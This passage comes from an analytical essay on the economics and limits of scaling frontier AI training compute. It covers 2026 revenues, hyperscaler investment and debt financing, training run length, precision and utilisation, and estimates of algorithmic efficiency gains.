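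At 2026 market prices, the rent would be much higher. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) estimates that a 100-megawatt site with Blackwell chips earns nearly $200 million a month. Fifty such sites would have the same power as Nesov's system and earn nearly $120 billion a year. But chips were scarce in 2026, and a tenant who signs for several years usually pays less.

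### What AI companies earn

Anthropic published its accounts in October 2026, when it applied to sell shares to the public. Its revenue in the first half of the year was $16.3 billion, 14 times as much as a year earlier, and $11.6 billion of that came in the second quarter, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books*. For the third quarter, thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* cites a Bloomberg figure of $16.8 billion, which is not in the prospectus. OpenAI has published much less. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) reports that OpenAI's revenue had passed $25 billion a year by February. In September, Axios put it near $70 billion, citing unnamed sources.

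| Company | Period | Revenue at a yearly rate | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | End of 2025 | about $9 billion | Epoch AI |
| Anthropic | Second quarter of 2026 | $46 billion | prospectus |
| Anthropic | Third quarter of 2026 | $67 billion | Bloomberg |
| OpenAI | February 2026 | over $25 billion | Epoch AI |
| OpenAI | September 2026 | near $70 billion | unnamed sources |

A rent of $45 billion would have taken almost all of Anthropic's revenue at the second-quarter rate and two-thirds of it at the third-quarter rate. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* calculates that at least $5.9 billion of Anthropic's $8.9 billion computing bill in the first half went to training, research and internal use. That is about $12 billion a year, and the rent would be almost four times as much.

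Yet Anthropic has already promised to pay more than Nesov's rent. Tom's Hardware estimates that its five largest computing deals will cost an average of about $103 billion a year once suppliers have delivered everything, although this covers many sites and includes inference. The public prospectus doesn't give the total of Anthropic's commitments, but IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* compares two outside figures. Reuters reported at least $518 billion over a decade, based on an earlier confidential version of the prospectus, and said Anthropic must pay about 80% of it whether or not it uses the capacity. MarketWatch's estimate of $807 billion includes spending that Anthropic may never have to make.

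Anthropic can afford some of this because running its models has become very profitable. In the first half, it kept about 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after paying for the computing that served its customers, up from 12 cents a year earlier. After also paying for partners' fees and marketing, it kept 66 cents. In the second quarter, it made its first operating profit, nearly $1 billion, after an operating loss of $8.1 billion in 2025. It also had $131 billion on hand, according to thezvi.

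Nesov's projection makes an exception for a transformative commercial success by about 2029, and revenue is well ahead of what he expected. In late 2025, he described $50 billion in annual revenue for the leading AI company by 2030 as a very conservative estimate. Anthropic had nearly reached that rate by mid-2026. He also estimated that a product mildly useful to everyone in the world earns about $100 billion a year. Anthropic and OpenAI together have passed that if the least certain figures in the table are right.

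By Nesov's rule, the $770 billion system would rent for about $260 billion a year. A company spending half its revenue on it would need $520 billion in annual revenue. To reach that, Anthropic's revenue would have to grow by about two-thirds a year for four years from its third-quarter rate. That is much slower than its recent growth, but its growth is already slowing, from almost 150% between the first and second quarters to 45% between the second and third.

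Commercial success can delay the slowdown but is unlikely to prevent it. When the price of the largest system rises 2.35-fold a year, a budget ten times larger extends the trend by only 2.7 years. Continuing the trend from 2030 to 2034 would require a system costing over $23 trillion, about three-quarters of US GDP in 2026.

### How much hyperscalers can pay themselves

Most of the money for clusters comes from the companies that rent them out. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, collected capital expenditure figures for Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle. Their totals include spending on warehouses and offices, and they compare worldwide spending with US GDP.

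| Year | Capital expenditure | Share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $155 billion | 0.6% |
| 2024 | $226 billion | 0.8% |
| 2025 | $381 billion | 1.2% |
| 2026 (forecast) | $755 billion | 2.4% |
| 2027 (estimate) | $1,090 billion | 3.4% |

Nesov's 2028 system is affordable on this scale. It would cost $100 billion a year for two years, and Wachter and Wachter expect Amazon alone to invest $285 billion in 2027. But $770 billion is about 70% of what they expect all five companies to invest that year.

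Forecasts of 2026 spending kept rising through the year. *AI investment boom puts Big Tech's free cash flow under pressure* (Khaleej Times, 2026) reports that in January analysts expected the five companies to invest about $485 billion that year, and in July they expected $730 billion. By September, Van Nieuwerburgh expected more than $800 billion. In November, *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026) put the total above $720 billion even without Oracle.

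The companies used to pay for nearly all of this from operating cash flow, the cash that their businesses generate before they invest. In 2026, their combined capital expenditure will exceed that cash flow for the first time, according to Van Nieuwerburgh. The gap is likely to widen. According to a Reuters analysis in July, the five companies' yearly operating cash flow will grow by $340 billion between 2025 and 2027, while their investment will grow by $534 billion. Oracle was in the weakest position, having invested 174% of its operating cash flow in the year to May.

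*Capex to Consume Nearly All Hyperscaler Operating Cash Flow in 2026* (Saxena, 2026) reports one analyst's forecast that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft will invest $1.8 trillion through 2028, about $600 billion more than their businesses generate. The investment forecast may be too low, since by Wachter and Wachter's figures the same four companies will invest nearly $1.7 trillion in 2026 and 2027 alone.

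Shareholders have started to react. Alphabet's free cash flow, which is what remains of operating cash flow after investment, was minus $9.07 billion in the third quarter of 2026, while analysts had expected almost exactly zero. Its shares fell more than 6% after hours, even though its cloud revenue had more than doubled to $30.7 billion, according to UA.News' *Alphabet reports negative free cash flow of $9.07 billion*. Meta's free cash flow also turned negative that quarter, and its shares fell 7% after it reported earnings. Meta still had over $82 billion in cash and securities, but Phillips (2026), in *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club*, concludes that the boom now depends on investors' willingness to keep funding it.

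Wachter and Wachter use this spending to infer what return the companies must expect. In their model, a company invests until one more dollar of equipment just pays for itself, so a sudden rise in investment can be used to estimate the gain that would justify it. Spending planned through 2027 makes sense if productivity in the AI sector rises about 2.7-fold. Wachter and Wachter warn that the companies risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow in proportion. A productivity gain of that size would add about 5 percentage points to economic growth by 2030, and repeated gains could add as many as 58. The result is a useful measure of what the companies expect, but it doesn't show that they are right, since the same method would have found high expectations among telecoms companies in 1999.

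### Meta's Hyperion deal, step by step

Companies that spend more than they earn can borrow, and many prefer to borrow through separate companies, which keeps the debt out of their own accounts. Van Nieuwerburgh describes how Meta financed its 2-gigawatt Hyperion campus.

1. Meta owned the whole project at first. It sold 80% to Blue Owl, an investment firm that specialises in private credit, for about $2.5 billion. The two companies hold the campus through a joint venture named Beignet.

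2. In October 2025, Beignet borrowed $27 billion, about 90% of the project's $30 billion cost. It was the largest single sale of investment-grade corporate debt in US history. Standard & Poor's rated the debt A+, one notch below Meta's own rating.

3. Meta agreed to rent the campus for four years from 2029, with four renewals that would take it to 2049, when the debt is due. Meta can leave part or all of the campus at each renewal.

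4. If Meta leaves, the owners offer that part of the campus for sale, and Meta pays the difference if the price is below an agreed minimum. With a minimum of $20 billion and a sale at $12 billion, to take invented figures, Meta would owe $8 billion.

The guarantee gives lenders most of the security of a 20-year lease, while accounting rules let Meta treat its commitment as much shorter. Meta will have to pay either the later rents or the guarantee, but neither appears as a debt on its balance sheet. In return, Meta pays more interest through its rent. Beignet's debt yields 6.58%, at least one percentage point more than Meta would probably have paid on its own bonds, which adds over $5 billion over the life of the debt.

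The price of $15 billion per gigawatt almost certainly excludes the chips, as is typical. Outside lenders mainly finance buildings and power, where debt often covers 70–80% of the cost, while hyperscalers use their own money for most of the computing equipment. So lenders have a claim on the parts that last longest, though a large campus with no tenant could still be hard to sell.

Deals of this kind have become common. Moody's, a credit rating agency, counted about $970 billion in hyperscalers' lease commitments, $660 billion of which did not appear on their balance sheets. PREA Quarterly (2026) reports that Hyperion's bond has eased fears that much data centre debt would fall due at once. Investors treat the bond almost like government debt. But chips elsewhere in the industry still lose value faster than their leases run out.

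### Borrowing against chips

Lenders have begun to finance chips as well. In November 2025, when Anthropic earned less than $9 billion a year, it announced that it would invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure. Epoch AI has since traced nearly $50 billion of debt financing this plan, much of it from early 2026, before Anthropic's revenue rose sharply.

Of this debt, $34.5 billion pays for more than a gigawatt of TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs. A special-purpose vehicle, a company that exists only for this deal, buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's lease payments cover the interest and repay the loans. If Anthropic stops paying, the chip company Broadcom, which benefits from TPU sales, can take over the lease or arrange for someone to buy the chips. Broadcom must then make up much of what the lenders are still owed, up to about $29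 billion.

Broadcom's promise covers $30 billion of the debt. Most of that pays 5.75% interest. The remaining $4.5 billion pays 8.5% because it has no such protection and its lenders are repaid last. Google gives similar support to $15.2 billion of construction debt at five data centres for the same plan.

These deals provide a check on Nesov's rent figure. Repaying $34.5 billion over five years at about 6% takes $8.2 billion a year for a little over a gigawatt of chips, or about $41 billion a year for 5 gigawatts. Repaying the construction debt for 5 gigawatts over ten years, at the 7.75% that one of the sites pays, adds about $8 billion a year. The total of $49 billion a year is close to Nesov's $45 billion, though it leaves out electricity and the developers' own investment.

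Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier computing, because Anthropic did not have to raise the full cost itself. Broadcom and the lenders hope to finance more than 20 gigawatts in the same way through 2028. At the price of the first deal, this would require close to $700 billion of debt for the chips alone.

That is strong evidence that money was available in 2026, but weaker evidence that it would be available in a downturn. Broadcom and Google, the guarantors, have much steadier incomes than Anthropic, the borrower, but they also profit from the AI boom, so a fall in demand could hurt all three. Some of Anthropic's suppliers are also its shareholders. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* reports that Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and Google has committed up to $40 billion. Anthropic, in turn, has promised to spend at least $110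 billion with Amazon and about $114.5 billion with Google. Nvidia has gone further in supporting a customer, agreeing to buy up to $6.3 billion of the cloud company CoreWeave's unsold capacity until 2032, according to Chicago Booth's *Money turning into pixels*.

AI companies are borrowing more through private credit, in which investment funds lend directly to companies. Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees (2026) report in *Financing the AI boom*, a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, that these loans have grown from almost nothing to over $200 billion, or nearly 8% of all private credit. They expect the total to reach $300–600 billion by 2030. AI companies pay an average of 6.2 percentage points above the benchmark interest rate, compared with 6.1 for other borrowers. Lenders therefore seem to consider AI no riskier than other business, while share prices imply exceptional profits.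 Aldasoro and colleagues suspect that either lenders are underestimating the risk or shareholders are expecting too much.

### Railways, telecoms and AI

Economies have paid for very large networks before. The table gives Van Nieuwerburgh's estimates of average yearly investment in earlier American booms, along with his later projection for AI.

| Investment boom | Years | Average share of US GDP |
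|---|---|---|
| Railways | 1865–1890 | 2.4% |
| Electrification | 1905–1925 | 1.1% |
| Interstate highways | 1956–1973 | 1.6% |
| Telecoms and fibre | 1996–2003 | 0.8% |
| AI (projected) | 2025–2032 | 3.6% |

The AI figure depends on developers completing 183 gigawatts of data centres by 2032, and shortages of power or chips could prevent this. But the spending expected for 2026 already matches the railway average and is well above telecoms investment's peak of 1.5% of GDP. Aldasoro and colleagues found that the AI boom was only half as large as the rise in technology investment during the 1990s, but they counted only data centres and chip factories in the United States, and their figures end in 2025, before investment roughly doubled.

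The railway boom shows that an economy can devote over 2% of its output to one kind of investment for decades. But the growth of training clusters depends on spending that rises every year. Between 2022 and 2026, the five companies' investment quadrupled as a share of GDP. If it quadrupled again by 2030, it would equal nearly a tenth of American GDP.

Telecoms companies laid far more fibre in the 1990s than their customers needed, and many of the companies went bankrupt. The unused cables kept much of their value because buried glass deteriorates slowly and most of the cost had gone into digging the trenches. When demand returned, companies could send more data through the same cables by attaching faster equipment to the ends.

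Chips can't be upgraded this way. If a dollar buys 1.4 times as much computing each year, a chip that sits idle for five years will compete with new ones that do more than five times as much work per dollar. IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *Huge Risks for the proposed $500B AI Investments* (2026) therefore warns lenders against treating chips like toll roads or power companies. The buildings and grid connections of an AI campus are more like fibre, but they make up only about a third of its cost. In a slump, owners would do better to keep renting out their chips at low prices than to store them for a recovery.

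### What a loss of funding would do to training

A loss of funding would probably affect the largest new clusters first. A company that buys chips for inference can start charging customers as soon as the chips are running. A bigger training system pays for itself only later, if it produces a better model and customers pay enough to use that model. Inference can also use many smaller sites, so cautious lenders would have little reason to finance a single huge one.

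Training at the existing scale depends much less on new investors. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic had almost $11 billion of revenue left after paying for serving, partners' fees and marketing. It spent about $5.9 billion on computing for training, research and internal use. Salaries and other costs more than used up the rest, but the total operating loss was only $0.7 billion. Without new investors, Anthropic could probably have continued at about that level for as long as its customers stayed, but it couldn't have paid the $103 billion a year that its new contracts require.

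If customers left too, companies might have more chips than they could use. Anthropic must pay for most of its contracted capacity whether or not it uses it, so it could put idle inference chips to work on experiments, synthetic data or reinforcement learning. Training would become cheaper for anyone who still had money, but only on existing chips at existing sites. The largest runs would be affected later, because projects like Hyperion are already funded and will open years after their lenders committed.

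Nesov expects that some companies, most likely Google, would survive a crash in reasonable shape and could then buy nearly finished sites from failed competitors and hire their researchers. One company might keep building larger clusters for a while even as total spending fell. Google has an advantage because it has long paid for data centres from its other businesses, though Alphabet's negative cash flow in late 2026 suggests there is a limit to how much they can fund.

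## How much can training runs grow without larger clusters?

A company whose clusters have stopped growing can still enlarge its training runs by training for longer, using lower-precision numbers, keeping the chips busier, or combining more of the chips it already has. Nesov's projection holds run length and utilisation fixed, so if either can still increase, the slowdown he expects would come later.

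### Longer runs

Frontier training runs have been getting about 1.4 times longer each year. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* covers 42 language models released since 2020, each among the five largest by training compute at release. Their training compute grew 4.8-fold a year. For 19 of them, Epoch AI could also work out how much compute the same hardware would have delivered in exactly one year, which grew only 3.2-fold a year. The two trends meet around March 2029 (90% interval February 2028 to November 2030), when a typical frontier run would last a full year.

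Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute to longer runs, but its own rates imply about a quarter. Dividing 4.8 by 3.2 leaves a factor of 1.5 a year for run length:

log 1.5 ÷ log 4.8 ≈ 0.26

Using 1.4 instead gives 21%. A third is still possible, because the 3.2 could be anywhere from 2.3 to 4.3. If runs stopped getting longer and nothing else changed, training compute would double about every seven months instead of every five.

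Epoch AI treats one year as the practical maximum length of a training run because a much longer run would produce a worse model than one that started later on better hardware. Suppose two companies each want a finished model in two years, and the largest system becomes 3.55 times as powerful each year, as in Nesov's figures. The first company starts at once and trains for 24 months. The second waits a year, then trains for 12 months on a system 3.55 times as fast, equivalent to 43 months on the first company's system. The second company gets 78% more training compute and can also use a year of improvements in methods.

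The best length for a run follows from the same reasoning. If each year's new systems do *g* times as much useful work as the previous year's, a run of *L* years that ends on a fixed date must start on a system *g*^*L* times weaker than the one available at the end. The work it does is proportional to *L* ÷ *g*^*L*, which is largest when *L* = 1 ÷ ln *g*. The table shows the results for four cases, two of which assume, purely for illustration, that better methods triple the value of each operation every year.

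| What improves while a company waits | Growth per year | Best run length |
|---|---|---|
| Computing per dollar only | 1.4 times | 36 months |
| Computing per dollar and spending | 3.55 times | 9.5 months |
| Computing per dollar and methods | 4.2 times | 8 months |
| All three | 10.7 times | 5 months |

The last row is close to the most aggressive scenario in Epoch AI's study *The Longest Training Run*, in which runs should not exceed six months. A run that misses the best length can still do nearly as much work. In the second row, a six-month run does 91% as much as the best one, and a twelve-month run does 97%. Competition between companies therefore probably favours the shorter run, which also frees the chips sooner.

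The limit on run length loosens when growth slows. If spending levelled off and methods stopped improving, a three-year run would make sense. Allowing runs that long moves the point where Epoch AI's trends meet from 2029 to 2031, with an 80% interval of 2028 to 2039. But longer runs gain little time. Extending a run on all of Abilene from 3.5 months to a year would raise its compute from 4 × 10²⁷ to about 1.4 × 10²⁸ FLOP, which replaces one year of cluster growth at Nesov's rate. A three-year run would replace not quite two years of growth, and customers would have to wait three years for the model.

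All this assumes that a run keeps the chips and methods it started with. Companies can avoid some of the loss by training in stages. For example, Epoch AI presumes that OpenAI built its reasoning models o1 and o3 on the older GPT-4o instead of starting again. OpenAI's main runs have also become only modestly longer. GPT-4's run took 90–100 days, according to leaked figures, and Epoch AI estimates 90–165 days for GPT-4.5, its much larger successor from early 2025.

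### Shorter numbers

According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), an H100 can perform 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, twice as many as on 16-bit numbers. Circuits that multiply shorter numbers take up less of the chip, and 8-bit numbers take half as long to move as 16-bit ones. Blackwell chips can also work with 4-bit numbers, which roughly doubles the peak speed again.

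The gain in a real run is usually smaller. Training changes each parameter by tiny amounts, and a small change is lost if it rounds back to the old value. A 16-bit format can represent about 65,000 values, an 8-bit format 256, and a 4-bit format only 16. Engineers therefore keep running totals and other sensitive steps in longer formats. If those steps take a fifth of the original time, doubling the speed of everything else makes the run only 1.67 times as fast.

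Training can halve the number of bits per number only four times between 16 bits and one, and the later halvings leave very few bits to calculate with. Some of the gain from lower precision is already in the forecasts, since Epoch AI's 2024 study of scaling to 2030 assumed a switch to 8-bit numbers. That switch was still incomplete in 2025. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) examined models from the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai and found that developers had reported 8-bit training for only one, MiniMax-M2.

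### Busier chips

Raising utilisation from Nesov's 40% to 60% would increase a run's compute by half. Many runs start below 40%. Denain and Wu assume 15–35% for pretraining on the H800, a version of the H100 with slower memory and slower links between chips.

Reinforcement learning uses chips much less efficiently than pretraining. Denain and Wu assume utilisation of 5–20% in their main text and 1–10% in their appendix, which shows how uncertain the figure is. The model spends much of this stage writing attempts one token at a time, and for each token the chips read the model's parameters from memory but do little arithmetic with them. If a company spends half its chip time on pretraining at 40% utilisation and half on reinforcement learning at 10%, its overall utilisation is 25%. Reinforcement learning has more room for improvement than pretraining, but a shift towards it lowers the average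 at first.

| Change on a cluster of fixed size | Increase in training compute |
|---|---|
| Run length from 3.5 months to a year | 3.4 times |
| 16-bit numbers to 8-bit, or all the way to 4-bit | 2–4 times |
| Utilisation from 40% to 50–60% | 1.25–1.5 times |
| All of these | about 9–21 times |

Together, these gains equal 1.7 to 2.4 years of growth at Nesov's 3.55-fold rate. This estimate is generous because it counts the full peak gain from shorter number formats, some of which companies have already used. Companies can't repeat these gains, so they would delay a slowdown without changing the growth rate that follows.

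### How companies divide their chips

A company can also give its largest run a bigger share of the chips it already uses. In 2024, OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development and $1.8 billion on inference, according to Epoch AI's analysis of press reports. Only about $500 million of the research and development money went to the final training runs of models it released, and the rest went to experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models it never released.

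Denain and Wu found that final training runs used 9.6% of OpenAI's research computing budget, compared with 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. A company behind the frontier might need fewer experiments because it can copy what has worked elsewhere. MiniMax's share fits that explanation but Z.ai's doesn't, and three companies are too few to show whether it is correct.

Inference's share of computing, relative to research, has been growing at OpenAI but has fallen at Anthropic. OpenAI divided its computing about evenly between the two in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). If that growth continued, inference would have overtaken research in 2026. Anthropic's 2025 figures come from Epoch AI, and its 2026 figures are Tom's Hardware's estimates from the company's prospectus.

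| Company and period | Research and training | Inference for users |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | 74% | 26% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | about half | about half |
| Anthropic, 2025 | 60% | 40% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | at least 66% | at most 34%, including free use |

Anthropic's research share includes its staff's use of Claude, so it somewhat overstates training's share. Even so, inference's share at both companies is below the 60–80% that Epoch AI's 2025 report gave for AI developers.

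### Moving chips to the largest run

Final training runs are a small part of a year's spending but can occupy much of a company's fleet while they last. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5 was trained on 40,000–100,000 H100s, probably from May to September 2024. OpenAI's fleet grew from about 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 to 386,000 a year later, so the company had roughly 200,000 in mid-2024. Training GPT-4.5 therefore used roughly 20–50% of the fleet.

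This helps to explain why Epoch AI's essay on lead times estimates that training runs can grow faster than the fleet for only one or two more years. In the essay, runs grow fivefold a year and OpenAI's fleet grows 2.2-fold, so the largest run's share of the fleet must rise by a factor of 2.3 each year. Starting from 30%, that share would reach 68% after one year and 100% after 18 months.

The 2.2 figure is growth in spending, but computing grows faster because a dollar buys more of it each year. Measured in H100-equivalents, OpenAI's fleet grew about fourfold in both 2024 and 2025. At that pace, the share would need to rise only 1.25-fold a year, and would take more than five years to go from 30% to 100%. How much larger training runs can get therefore depends mostly on how long the fleet keeps growing this fast.

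World chip supply also limits this growth. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the world's operating AI chips at the end of 2025. If their fleets quadruple each year while the world's total triples, a 20% share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches roughly 80% within five. Their fleets could then grow only as fast as the world's. By October 2026, new AI computing capacity was growing about 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. To sustain fourfold growth, total spending on chips and data centres would have to more than double every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI considers that feasible only if AI greatly accelerates economic growth.

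When a company moves chips to a large training run, it also loses some of the work those chips were doing, such as experiments. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer, a publication that covers AI, that using about half of OpenAI's chips for one three-month run "would be pretty irresponsible". Companies use experiments to learn which methods are worth using in a large run, so cutting them can waste the run. Grok 4 may be an example. xAI put an exceptional amount of computing into it, an approach that Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology describes as brute force. The model was still not clearly better than smaller rivals.

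Taking chips from inference reduces revenue. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic earned almost $7 for each dollar it spent on the computing that served customers. The last few chips earn less than that average, but Anthropic was already paying extra for short-term capacity to meet demand, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*. Anthropic may also be unable to use some inference chips for research, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft use them to run Claude for their own cloud customers. These chips made up roughly a tenth of Anthropic's computing in 2025.

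### Why GPT-5 probably used less compute than GPT-4.5

OpenAI apparently reduced the share of its chips that it gave to its next main model, GPT-5, when it had a chance to increase it. Each earlier whole-numbered GPT had used about 100 times as much training compute as the one before, but GPT-5, released in August 2025, very likely used less than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025).

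The estimate covers only the final run. Total spending on developing GPT-5 was probably higher, since OpenAI's research computing budget rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025.

One explanation is that OpenAI had too few chips. You estimated that it had around 500,000 at the start of 2025, and that a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would need at least 200,000 and probably more. At 40% utilisation with 16-bit numbers, that run would take about 320,000 H100s three months. A run 100 times the size of GPT-4's would have needed about 800,000. In an interview quoted in Lockwood's *GPT 4.5*, OpenAI's chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, said that GPT-4.5 was already too large to train on any single cluster the company could use.

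The other explanation is that OpenAI had found a cheaper way to improve its models. Until about September 2024, most developers used roughly 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for all later training. Developers then began using new reinforcement learning methods to train models to reason at length before answering. Tripling the compute for this later stage helped at least as much as tripling it for pretraining, and cost far less because the stage used so little compute to begin with. Epoch AI estimates that the new methods gave the same performance with about a tenth of the pretraining compute. In its illustration, a model with $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of later training performs as well as an earlier one with $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of later training. The factor of ten is rough and varies between benchmarks.

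A shortage of chips can explain why GPT-5 was not 100 times the size of GPT-4, but not why it was smaller than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had already trained. The methods that need less compute explain that better, together with a shortage of time. OpenAI could have applied them to GPT-4.5, but a larger model needs more compute for every experiment and every attempt at a task, and OpenAI also had to collect suitable tasks. Anthropic's models were ahead at coding, and OpenAI was under pressure to release something quickly. A smaller model was also cheaper to run. OpenAI charged 10–15 times as much per token for GPT-4.5 as for GPT-4o.

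The disappointment with GPT-4.5 is therefore weak evidence that pretraining had stopped working. *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, a blog post by tmychow, uses benchmark results from eight Llama 3 models to estimate the gains from more pretraining compute. Meta released these models within eight months, and they range from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. GPT-4.5, which used about ten times GPT-4's pretraining compute, did at least as well as this trend predicted. It disappointed people because other methods had begun to offer more improvement for the same resources.

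GPT-5 was also less of an exception than it seems. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, used less than three times GPT-4's training compute. The largest training runs grew about fivefold a year, but some of the resulting models, such as Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, were not clearly better. So for a while, AI improved quickly even though the leading models' training compute grew only slowly.

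### How long reinforcement learning can fill the gap

Reinforcement learning could grow so fast because it began as a tiny part of training. Epoch AI cites an estimate that its compute grows tenfold every four months. Starting at 1% of pretraining compute, it would reach 10% after four months and equal pretraining after eight, a hundredfold increase that would only double the compute of the whole run. Another four months at that pace would bring the whole run to about 11 times its original size.

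After that, more reinforcement learning needs about as many extra chips as more pretraining would. In September 2025 Epoch AI expected the rapid growth to last not much more than a year. Low utilisation further increases the need for chips, since the same number of operations takes four times as many chip-hours at 10% utilisation as at 40%. But most reinforcement learning work can run at separate sites, including older clusters.

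A company can also use more compute each time a trained model works on a problem, by having it reason for longer or try several solutions and choose the best. This doesn't require a larger training run, but every answer requires the extra compute.

Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* examines how to divide compute between training and inference. If ten times the training compute lets a model reach the same performance with a tenth of the inference, a company that uses 1 unit on training and 100 on inference could instead use 10 on each, reducing its total from 101 to 20. If it takes only about three times the training to save nine-tenths of the inference, total compute is lowest when the company uses twice as much on training as on inference. Either way, a company that keeps increasing one while holding the other fixed soon uses far more compute than it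 needs to. Extra inference can compensate for a training run that has stopped growing, but doing so takes more and more compute.

The world's capacity to run AI models is growing faster than its raw chip capacity. Between late 2025 and late 2026, capacity to run AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, grew 4.6-fold, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, according to Epoch AI.

### Training compute since GPT-5

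Epoch AI predicted in 2025 that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5, because OpenAI would have many more chips and could no longer expand reinforcement learning with little compute. It was less sure that there would be enough good pretraining data and reinforcement learning tasks. You did not expect a pretraining run of 10²⁷ FLOP until 2027.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, but there is little evidence to judge these forecasts by. As of May 2026, Epoch AI had only limited data on the training compute of closed frontier models released after early 2025. It is also unclear how to count a model's training compute. If a larger model writes the training text for a smaller one, part of the larger model's training compute should arguably count toward the smaller one's total too.

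The supply of chips is better known. By the end of 2025, OpenAI had access to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. A three-month run of 10²⁷ FLOP would have used about 18% of them, compared with well over half of the 500,000 OpenAI had a year earlier. If OpenAI still trained nothing that large in 2026, a chip shortage alone no longer explains why.

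## Can better algorithms take the place of larger clusters?

Training for longer, using lower-precision numbers and keeping chips busier can replace about two years of cluster growth, but a company can make these changes only once. Improvements in training methods have no obvious limit. Nearly all language models now use the transformer, a network design from 2017 that learns more from the same amount of compute than its predecessors. Researchers have kept refining it and improving the text it learns from. Each improvement lets a company train an equally good model with less compute, or a better one with the same compute. If improvements came fast enough, models could keep getting better at the same rate even if clusters almost stopped growing, and the fifth premise of the argument for a limit would be wrong.

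### How researchers measure algorithmic efficiency

The usual measure compares an old method with a new one at equal performance:

efficiency gain = compute the old method needs ÷ compute the new method needs

A run's effective compute is its physical compute multiplied by this gain. It equals the compute the old method would have needed to produce an equally good model. Better training data also counts towards the gain, which is why Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* uses the term "software progress".

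In 2020, Hernandez and Brown rebuilt 15 image-recognition models and found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a network from 2012, had fallen 44-fold in seven years. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* points out that this result depends on the choice of target. An old method can reach an easy target with a little more compute, which makes algorithms seem to matter less, but it might need an impossible amount to reach a hard one, which makes algorithms seem to explain almost everything.

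The standard estimate for language models is that the pretraining compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months, or falls roughly threefold a year. This estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which fitted a statistical model to 231 systems from 2012 to 2023. The fit assumes that all developers had equally good methods at any given time, which is clearly false and could make the estimate much too high or too low.

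Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, took a different route. They combined the scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale, then related capability to training compute:

capability = *k* × ln(training compute) + *b*

Here *k* is how much extra compute helps when the training recipe stays the same, and *b* is the quality of the recipe. They estimated *k* from three families of Meta's Llama models, since models within a family share a recipe and differ in size. The average was 0.168. Among the most capable models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of:

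e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6 a year

Small differences in *k* greatly change the yearly gain. Llama 2 has a *k* of 0.20, which gives a fourfold gain a year, while Llama 3.1 has a *k* of 0.12, which gives about twentyfold. Ho and colleagues put the full range at 1 to 50 times a year.

### Catching up is easier than leading

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), distinguishes two rates that people often confuse. Catch-up progress is the fall in compute needed to match an existing model. Frontier progress is the improvement that better methods bring to the best models at a given amount of compute.

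Catch-up is easy to observe. MIRI took a series of scores on a broad benchmark index and plotted the least training compute anyone had used to reach each score by each date. Between 2023 and 2025, the median slope was a 16-fold fall per year, and the weighted average was about 60-fold. The slopes for individual scores ranged from 2-fold to 30,000-fold because each is based on only a handful of models. A commenter on the full post suspected that Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, which used unusually large amounts of compute for their quality, had inflated the result. Leaving both out reduced the weighted average to 44-fold but did not change the median.

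Frontier progress is much harder to measure because researchers need to know how well an old method would have worked with far more compute than anyone gave it. They usually have to extrapolate from smaller models.

A follower can also save compute in ways that a leader can't. In distillation, a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with about 3% of the teacher's training compute. Estimates of efficiency usually leave out the teacher's compute, so some of the catch-up progress they measure depends on large training runs and could not replace them.

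The table gives the main estimates. They have different levels of confidence, so the widths of their ranges are only roughly comparable.

| Source | What falls or improves | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | pretraining compute for equal performance | about 3 times | 1.5–64 times, on updated data |
| Ho and colleagues | training compute, using the most capable models | about 6 times | 1–50 times |
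| Ho and colleagues | training compute, using the models with the best recipes | about 9 times | 3–40 times |
| MIRI | compute needed to catch up | 16–60 times | 2–200 times, around a forecast of 20 |
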